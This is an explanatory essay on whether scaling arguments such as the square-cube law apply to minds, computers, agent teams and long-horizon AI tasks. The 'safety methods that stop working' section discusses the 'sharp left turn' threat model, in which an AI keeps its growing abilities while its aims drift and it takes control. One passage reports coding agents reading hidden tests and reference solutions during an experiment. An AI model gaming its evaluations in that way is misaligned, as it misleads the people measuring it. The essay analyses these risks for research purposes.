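People also make the opposite mistake of thinking something is impossible because they cannot picture it or picture it at the wrong scale. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite. If it had an edge, someone could throw a spear at it, and the spear would either fly through or bounce off something beyond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives this as an early example of a beautiful thought experiment that fails. Space could be finite and have no edge, like a circle but in three dimensions. The entry warns people who imagine such scenarios to watch for "physical scale effects". Over the length of a spear throw, a space that curves back on itself would look the same as an infinite one.

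The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland collected similar cases in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that waves in the air could be sound, and William Blake and Goethe could not conceive that small particles could be light. The Churchlands then invented their own case, the luminous room, to answer John Searle.

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. He imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) turned this into an argument with three axioms: programs are purely formal (syntactic), minds have contents (semantics),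 and syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. He concluded that programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

The Churchlands wrote a parallel argument about light, which they imagined a critic putting to James Clerk Maxwell soon after 1864, when Maxwell suggested that light is an electromagnetic wave. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance, so electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet or a charged ball up and down. On Maxwell's theory the man is making electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

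The room is dark because the man moves his hand far too slowly. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, and the Churchlands estimate that he is too slow by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he moves his hand back and forth once a second, he makes a wave 300,000 kilometres long, and no eye responds to it.

The radiation is also very weak. The power that a shaken charge radiates grows as the fourth power of the frequency of the shaking. Suppose the ball carries a tenth of a microcoulomb, a plausible amount of static electricity, and moves ten centimetres to either side of its midpoint once a second. It radiates about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ watts, so it would take more than six hundred years to emit the energy of one photon, or particle, of green light.

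A faster arm would not help, because a ball moving ten centimetres each way at the frequency of light would have to travel about a million times faster than light. Ordinary light comes from electrons that move over distances about the size of an atom. So the critic's room contains the right kind of process, but its design could never produce visible light.

In the Churchlands' story, Maxwell can say that the room is full of light too feeble to see, but people in the 1860s would laugh at him. His best reply is to point out that the third axiom assumes what the critic has to prove, that the dark room is no evidence either way, and that only research can settle what light is. The Churchlands gave Searle the same reply. They agreed that the man and his rule book do not understand Chinese, and they doubted that programs of that kind would ever produce a mind. But they objected that he had no right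 to infer a general law from how the room looks.

The scale of the Chinese room is as hard to picture as the frequency of light. In one version, which Searle also says would not understand Chinese, the rule book simulates a Chinese speaker's brain. By the Churchlands' figures, a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If each carries ten signals a second, a man carrying out one step a second would need 32 million years to work through the 10¹⁵ steps in one second of brain activity. Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people playing the parts of brain cells, but the Churchlands answered that a fair simulation would need the populations of more than 10,000 earths. People who picture a man shuffling cards or a crowded gymnasium are not picturing a system of the required scale.

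Searle replied that speed and size do not matter, because the two cases differ in kind. Light is "a causal story right down to the ground", and researchers could learn more about what electromagnetic waves do. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no physical powers to discover. He could read the symbols in his room as chess moves, and someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions, so nothing in the symbols themselves makes them Chinese. If the Churchlands meant the physical machine that runs the program, he accepted that it has causal powers, but strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant. He also called his third axiom a logical truth, which does not depend on how the room looks.

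Given this reply, the luminous room provides no positive reason to think that symbols can acquire meaning, and if the third axiom is a logical truth, a room running 10¹⁵ times as fast would understand no more than the slow one. But Searle has not shown that the axiom is a logical truth. A running program is a physical process in which some states cause others in a fixed pattern. A defender of strong AI can hold that this pattern produces understanding, whatever the hardware is made of. Searle's two options leave out that position, because the pattern has causes and effects but is not tied to one material. Nobody has shown that such a pattern is enough for understanding. The feeling that nobody in the room understands Chinese is weak evidence either way, since people would have the same feeling about a single brain cell.

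### What the scenario has to state

"A mind a million times faster than a human one", like "a man sixty feet tall", is easy to say but leaves out the physical details that determine whether it is possible. Suppose the mind is a human brain of ordinary tissue in which everything happens a million times as fast and each signal uses the same energy as before. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the fast one would need 20 megawatts and would reach the boiling point of water in less than a fiftieth of a second. Its fastest nerve signals would have to travel at about 40% of the speed of light. Such a brain is impossible, but the calculation does not apply to a machine that carries out the same steps in another material, uses far less energy for each, and has some way of shedding the heat. To judge whether a fast mind is possible, we need to know what speeds up, what stays fixed, and what the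 system is made of.

They also need to know how much stronger the original is than it needs to be, which even people who know the square-cube law can forget. A wine glass scaled up for a giant ten times a man's height would hold its wine, although Hamkins writes that a giant's scaled-up glasses would be too weak to do so. Wine ten centimetres deep, in a glass four centimetres in radius with walls a millimetre thick, puts a stress of about 40,000 pascals on the walls. In the giant's glass the stress is ten times as much, 400,000 pascals, but ordinary glass can withstand tens of millions.

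If the conclusion of a thought experiment depends on whether some property is present, the experiment has to include a way to detect that property. The critic in the dark room used his eyes, which cannot detect a wave 300,000 kilometres long. A coil of wire and a sensitive meter would have detected the moving magnet. Searle and the Churchlands had no such instrument for detecting understanding, and they did not agree on what one would measure.

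## What would a square-cube law for intelligent agents need?

A scaling argument about intelligent agents needs the same four things that let Galileo work out the size at which a beam breaks: a measure of size, two quantities that grow with size at different known rates, a design that stays the same as size increases, and a definite point of failure.

Suppose that a burden grows as size to the power p, and the capacity to bear it grows as size to the power q, with p larger than q. If the burden takes up a fraction f of the capacity at the original size, the design fails when its size is multiplied by

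critical enlargement = (1/f)^(1/(p − q))

If a beam carries 5% of its breaking stress, and the exponents of length for its load and its strength differ by 1, it will break when enlarged 20 times. If the exponents differed by ½, it would break at 400 times, and if they differed by 0.1, at about ten trillion. So we need to know the exponents and the starting fraction, not just that the load grows faster than the strength, to tell whether the limit is close or far beyond anything people would build.

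Some of the scaling laws proposed for AI have known growth rates. Heat in a large computer follows the square-cube law exactly, researchers have measured exponents for the messages that teams of AI agents send each other, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Intelligence may also get harder and harder to improve, but researchers have measured an exponent for this only in computer chips. The claim that safety methods fail on strong systems is still an analogy.

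### Heat and delay in a large computer

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. If a sphere of radius R produces w watts in each cubic metre, it produces 4πR³w/3 watts in all, which must leave through a surface of 4πR². The heat leaving each square metre is therefore

wR/3

Doubling the radius doubles it. Small mammals lose heat too fast for the same reason that large computers lose it too slowly.

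In empty space the sphere can cool only by radiating, and the radiated power grows as the fourth power of the surface's absolute temperature. The sphere in the table has the power density of a human brain, which gives off 20 watts from about 1.4 litres of tissue.

| Radius | Heat leaving each square metre | Surface temperature needed | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 480 watts | 30 °C | 0.7 billionths of a second |
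| 10 m | 48,000 watts | 680 °C | 67 billionths of a second |
| 1 km | 4.8 million watts | 2,800 °C | 6.7 millionths of a second |
| 6,000 km | 29 billion watts | 26,000 °C | 0.04 seconds |

The computer in the last row is nearly as big as the earth, and its surface is more than four times as hot as the sun's. Anders Sandberg studied machines of this size in a 1999 paper. Hanson (1999) announced it in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* as a review of the physical limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication. One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processors and memory fill only the outermost 1.35 kilometres. Optical links between them take up more than 99.9% of the volume, although only 1% of the links are long-range.

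Wiring becomes the limit because of another square-cube relation. If every processor needs a few links that run across the machine, the volume of wire grows as the number of processors times R. The machine's volume grows as R cubed, so the number of processors can grow only as R squared.

In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated the largest sphere that could cool itself by radiation without melting, with a maximum temperature of 3,600 kelvin. The radius can be at most 29 centimetres at the power density of a computer chip, which he put at 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and 2 kilometres at the power density of a brain. The larger sphere has the volume of about 24 trillion human brains, so cooling does limit size, but the limit is far above the size of a human brain.

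How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on how fast its parts work. Sandberg's rule of thumb is that the parts can stay in step if a signal crosses the machine in about one processing cycle. At a billion cycles a second, that allows a radius of 15 centimetres even if signals travel at the speed of light. A machine 6,000 kilometres in radius would have to slow down to 25 cycles a second. Brains work at similar speeds, since neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and signals between them can take a tenth of a second. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) argues that an optical system could combine information across the surface of the earth if it ran at the slow rhythms the human cortex uses to do this.

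Running slowly also reduces heat in the reversible computing that Sandberg considered, which wastes very little energy at low speeds. Cutting the speed to about 3% cuts the heat by a factor of a thousand. The sphere can then be a thousand times as wide and do about thirty million times as much computing in total. But it becomes less unified, because the regions that can stay synchronised grow only about thirtyfold in width. Sandberg suggests organising such a machine as a hierarchy, with fast local groups that exchange results more slowly.

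Pumping coolant through the sphere is only a partial solution, because the pipes take up a larger share of its volume as it grows. Robert Bradbury argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) that friction in the pipes of a Jupiter-sized computer would waste most of its energy, and he preferred nested shells around a star. A solid planet-sized machine also has Galileo's original problem. Sandberg told StatNano (2024) that with too much of its mass in one place it "could implode under its own weight". Spreading the mass out, as data centres already do on a small scale, solves both problems. None of these limits applies to intelligence itself.

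### The number of possible plans

An agent that plans by checking every possibility soon runs out of time. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion plans of ten steps and a hundred billion billion plans of twenty. A computer a thousand times as fast can check plans three steps longer in the same time, regardless of how many steps the slower computer could manage.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, used this growth to explain why AI had disappointed people. He wrote his survey in 1972 for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, after two months of reading and correspondence in a field that was new to him. It appeared with comments from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He blamed a general "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion", the rapid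 growth in the number of ways to combine the items a program knows about. In theorem-proving, he wrote, this growth quickly cancelled any benefit from faster computers. He thought machines could feasibly learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits, and reading handwriting seemed "completely out of reach".

Lighthill noticed that programs did well when their programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the problem. He saw this as a serious setback for the more ambitious hopes for AI. According to an overview published with Lighthill's report, British academics and funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

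John McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. A heuristic, in the usual sense, is a device for reducing it. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further multiplies the work by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot change the decision. At best, it reduces the number of positions to about the square root, which lets the same computer look twice as far ahead. McCarthy lost a £250 bet on how much chess programs would improve by 1978, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion.

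Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists larger problems that computers have solved since. One was to find the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities, an example of the travelling-salesman problem. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. For another travelling-salesman problem, with 1.9 million cities, a program found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Programs also read handwriting, transcribe ordinary speech and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

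These programs did not check the possibilities one by one. Lighthill's argument, like Newcomb's, used the wrong quantity. The number of possible plans does grow exponentially, but a program's running time depends on how many it has to examine. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case and an exact answer, while most practical problems have some structure, and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough.

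The explosion is also a poor reason to expect that machines will stop near the human level, because people face it too. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly. They would only need better rough methods than ours. (Long plans can also fail because errors compound, however few alternatives there are.)

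### Designing a better designer

Some people expect each AI system to design a more intelligent successor. The writer Ramez Naam argued that this process would soon run down because higher levels of intelligence are harder to create. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he supposed that the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, so an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself.

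The 70% seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70% of 2. But on that scale the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1. To build an AI with an intelligence of 2, the team must have done four units of design work. That AI can do eight units in the same time, so its successor has an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8.

The table continues this for five generations, with the same time for each. In the middle column, each AI designs its successor from scratch. In the last column, each AI keeps the existing design and does only the extra work.

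| Generation | Intelligence if each starts from nothing | Intelligence if each builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Limit | 4 | none |

Both columns use Naam's square law. One levels off at twice the intelligence of the first AI, and the other keeps rising by nearly 2 a generation. In an explosion the gains would get larger and larger, and neither column shows that, so Naam has a point about speed. Whether progress stops depends on a detail of the design process that his exponent doesn't capture.

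Gwern makes the related objection that an AI could copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent. Naam's follow-up post shows growth levelling off for almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence, but it also assumes a fixed amount of computation, and a capable AI could get more. In any case, improvement could level off far above the human level.

Gwern compares animal brains, where extra neurons already seem to give diminishing returns. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human 113 times as many as a cat. People are not obviously 113 times as clever as cats, but the difference was enough for people to remake the planet. Small advantages also add up over repeated games. By Gwern's figures, a leading chess program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game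 matches.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) relies on measured trends instead of an assumed exponent. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, partly on the grounds that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a total increase of about three millionfold. The research needed for each doubling therefore grew roughly as the number of transistors to the power 0.19.

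An exponent that low slows progress without stopping it, and chip companies compensated by spending far more on research. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of the process without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast.

He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. For the games, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that would settle whether to use ratings or odds, and a scaling law's exponent can't be determined without one.

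Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt that intelligence will explode within months. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent agent can exist, since slow progress can still go far given enough time. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge.

### Teams of agents

Haldane ended his essay by claiming that every human institution has a best size, just as every animal does. Greek democracies had to be small because citizens gathered to hear speeches and vote. Representative government made a democratic nation possible, and he thought broadcasting might bring the Greek form back on a national scale. He thought Henry Ford could run Andorra or Luxembourg as a single business, but he could no more picture a completely socialised British Empire than an elephant turning somersaults. He did not say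 which quantity would outgrow which as a state got larger, so his claim about socialism remains an analogy.

For a team of AI agents, an obvious candidate is the number of pairs. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 of them. If each agent adds one unit of work and each pair uses up c units in coordination, then

output = n − c × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose each agent produces one unit of output, and communication between each pair of agents uses up c units. With c at 0.05, total output peaks at 20 or 21 agents and falls to zero at 41. This model has everything a square-cube law needs, provided that every pair has to communicate.

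*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) tested this by logging the messages in about 1,900 runs by teams of coding agents, all using the same Claude model. In one task, each agent wrote some of the steps in a chain of calculations. As teams grew from two agents to eight, the number of messages increased nearly as the square of team size (exponent 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.17). Much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time.

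On a longer chain, the average number of messages a team sent rose from 21 with four agents to 47 with eight, but stayed at 47 with sixteen. The largest teams mostly stopped writing to individual agents and broadcast to everyone instead, a change that Haldane hoped would help large democracies.

However, this count treats a broadcast as one message, although in a team of sixteen the other fifteen agents may all have to read it. If every agent reads every broadcast, the number of messages received rises from about 120 in a team of eight to about 520 in a team of sixteen, a little more than four times as many for twice the agents. The square law may therefore apply to messages read rather than messages written.

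Shared files reduced the growth more convincingly in another task, where each agent held part of a single specification. When Destefanis and Aste made the teams coordinate through files, the exponent for all coordination, including reading and writing the files, fell from 1.7–2.1 to 1.1–1.3.

One design did have a critical size. An eight-step invoice calculation succeeded in nine runs out of ten with two agents and with four, but failed in all ten runs with eight agents, who had one step each. The agents never agreed whether to round at every step or once at the end, because the question involved two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. Sixteen agents with one step each succeeded on a different calculation in all twenty runs, so the failure came from how the work was divided rather than from the number of agents. The agents could access the hidden tests and reference solutions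 in these runs, and often read them, so the success rates are weaker evidence than the message counts.

Extra agents can help or hurt a great deal, depending on the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, teams with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. The average effect across all tasks was close to zero. More agents tended to hurt when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination still used up the budget.

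In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight software tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents and counted tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Total tokens rose with team size, so a single agent always used the fewest. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but this is weak evidence for a best team size, because it may only mean that each agent had less to do. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the software.

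Coordination comes closer than the other candidates to a square-cube law for agents, because researchers have measured both how it grows and some of the ways it fails. The exponent of that growth changes with the task and with how the agents communicate, just as a critical size changes with the design. Coordination also depends on the number of agents, and a single agent that becomes more capable adds no new pairs to coordinate.

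### Safety methods that stop working

People who fear AI also argue from scale. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued that methods for giving an AI the aims its makers intend may work on weak systems and fail on strong ones, because a system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its aims do.

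Soares reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and the world corrects a system that thinks badly. Nothing corrects its aims in the same way, since a system can pursue almost any aim with accurate thinking. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them abilities that turned out to be good enough to reach the moon, but not the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. Many of them use contraception. Soares expected the change in AI to come abruptly, and called it the "sharp left turn".

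The argument has the same form as Galileo's, with ability as the growing load and safety methods as the beam. But Soares gave no units or growth rates for either. He also had to assume that safety methods would not improve fast enough as the systems grew, whereas the Venetian shipwrights braced their larger ships more heavily. A defender of Soares can answer that the shipwrights had seen ships break and could build another, but that if the first strong AI with the wrong aims takes control, people will have no chance to make the next one safer.

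Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized the evolutionary example in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Evolution changes genes over many generations, while a brain learns within a lifetime. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned died with them. Once people could pass on what they knew, human abilities grew rapidly with little genetic change, and evolution was too slow to respond. Pope argues that AI training has no such gap, because developers shape a system's abilities and its aims directly and through the same process.

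Pope's reply removes much of the support Soares drew from evolution. It does not show that aims carry over as well as abilities do, and Soares's point that the world corrects bad thinking more reliably than bad aims still stands. Experiments on systems of several sizes could make the dispute quantitative, much as Fermi used small piles to work out how large a reactor had to be. Suppose a safety method fails in 1% of cases, and its failure rate doubles with every tenfold increase in training computation. After six such increases, it would fail in 64% of cases. If the failure rate halved each time instead, the method would become more reliable as the systems grew.

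## Does planning break down as tasks grow longer?

Even an agent whose aims never change may fail at a long task, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument against language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time, choosing each based on those before it. If every token has a small chance of making the answer wrong, and the error is never corrected, the chance that the answer is still correct shrinks exponentially as it gets longer. LeCun titled his slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" and thought that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

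### Errors that multiply

The argument applies to plans as well as to sentences. Let p be an agent's step accuracy, the probability that it carries out one step correctly. If p is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the task, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

An agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 completes ten steps 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5). So

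50% horizon = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For a different success rate, replace 0.5 with that rate.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed 50% of the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore handle tasks ten times as long. Likewise, one of Galileo's beams can be ten times as large before it breaks if its material is ten times as strong for its weight.

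LeCun's argument therefore gives a critical length for an agent of fixed accuracy, but it limits agents in general only if something also stops the error rate from falling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. An agent has to raise its step accuracy only from 98.9% to 99.5% to double its horizon from 64 steps to 128, and the next doubling takes about a quarter of a percentage point. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to be slowing to a stop, while the length of task that the agent could complete kept doubling.

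The assumption that one error ruins the task is often false. A programmer who runs tests after each change finds many of the faults, and an agent can do the same. If an agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage. Its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

Steps are also hard to define. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them mattered, because they changed something outside the run: one renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. LeCun's formula gives the longer run a much lower chance of success, but the run may be longer because the agent keeps recovering from its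 mistakes.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out a long plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the list of words was the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying it out.

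They first tested two families of models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the horizon formula, that corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn.

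Models with more parameters lasted longer, and the benefit did not appear to shrink as models grew. This is a little surprising, since extra parameters mainly help a model store knowledge, and the task didn't require any. Sinha and colleagues did not fit an exponent, because neither model family had more than four sizes.

Accuracy fell during a run partly because the models' own earlier errors were in their input. Sinha and colleagues showed this by varying the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. This decline was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the models made more errors when the record contained more wrong answers, and increasing model size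 did not fix this.

A likely reason is that these models learn mainly by predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. An error therefore does more damage than LeCun's formula predicts, because it also lowers the accuracy of later steps. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from their input reduced it.

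For versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the models' tendency to produce text that resembles what came before, or it may help that the models work out each turn from scratch, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

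Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Assuming a constant error rate and no corrections, GPT-5 made about one error in every 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in every 1,900.

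Newer models have since overtaken these, which all date from 2025, so the step counts are a poor guide to what is possible now. The comparison between ways of scaling is more useful. More parameters reduced one cause of failure and left another unchanged, while more computation per answer, in models trained to use it, also removed the second cause. Someone who had tested only larger models without reasoning might have mistaken a flaw in the models' design for a general limit on long tasks.

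### Tasks measured in human hours

Adding up 2,000 numbers takes a long time but is not difficult, and several people could split the list. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, is interested in tasks that cannot be divided this way, such as debugging a complicated program in which each repair exposes a new fault. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

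METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in this way, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it estimates this. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

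ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a is higher for more capable agents, and b determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power a/b. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

The curve falls more gently than the one given by LeCun's formula. The table compares two hypothetical agents, each with a two-hour horizon. The first agent's odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, while the second makes errors at a constant rate per hour of human work.

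| Task length | Success on METR's kind of curve | Success with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

A gentler curve makes sense if tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit the agent. METR found such differences when it tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

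If an agent's step accuracy varies between tasks, applying the formula pⁿ to its average accuracy p underestimates how often it completes long tasks of n steps. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.98 on the other half. Its average is 0.9895, so the formula predicts that it will complete 12% of 200-step tasks. It actually completes 82% of the first half and 2% of the second, or 42% overall.

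### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Ajeya Cotra's forecast failed. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

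On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its chart in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

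The horizon has grown from minutes to a working week in under four years, which implies that step accuracy has kept improving and that the critical length in LeCun's argument has increased several hundredfold. Some of that growth came from better training and from software that lets agents use tools and check their work, so it does not measure the effect of parameters or computation alone.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR has few very long tasks, and it often had to estimate how long the longest ones take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

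ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A bias that grew with task length could change the slope, for instance if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. The published data cannot rule this out.

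### Is a tenfold increase always the same size?

The horizon has risen by several factors of ten, from GPT-4's four minutes to a working week, but each factor of ten may not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty from which systems succeeded at which tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data.

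They found that METR's tasks get harder for AI systems fairly steadily with each doubling of task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability was therefore enough to extend a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger gain. When they tested the curve on tasks held back from the fitting, it predicted success better than the straight line did on all twelve of their measures.

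The correction mostly affects older systems, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their rescaled estimates of ability almost matched the horizons on METR's original chart. The chart therefore seems to record the growth in ability well, even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

Their result matters more for forecasts. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so at the current doubling time horizons would take some 20 months to grow from one to the other. But the tasks they analysed go up to only about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond that. It might rise more slowly again, in which case horizons would jump from days to months with little gain in ability, or it might rise faster and slow their growth. Like the seabirds'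 wingbeats, the trend is weak evidence about cases far outside the range measured.

### Work that nobody can score automatically

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check. Its November update adds some that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar", but it rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", apparently a lower standard than usefulness.

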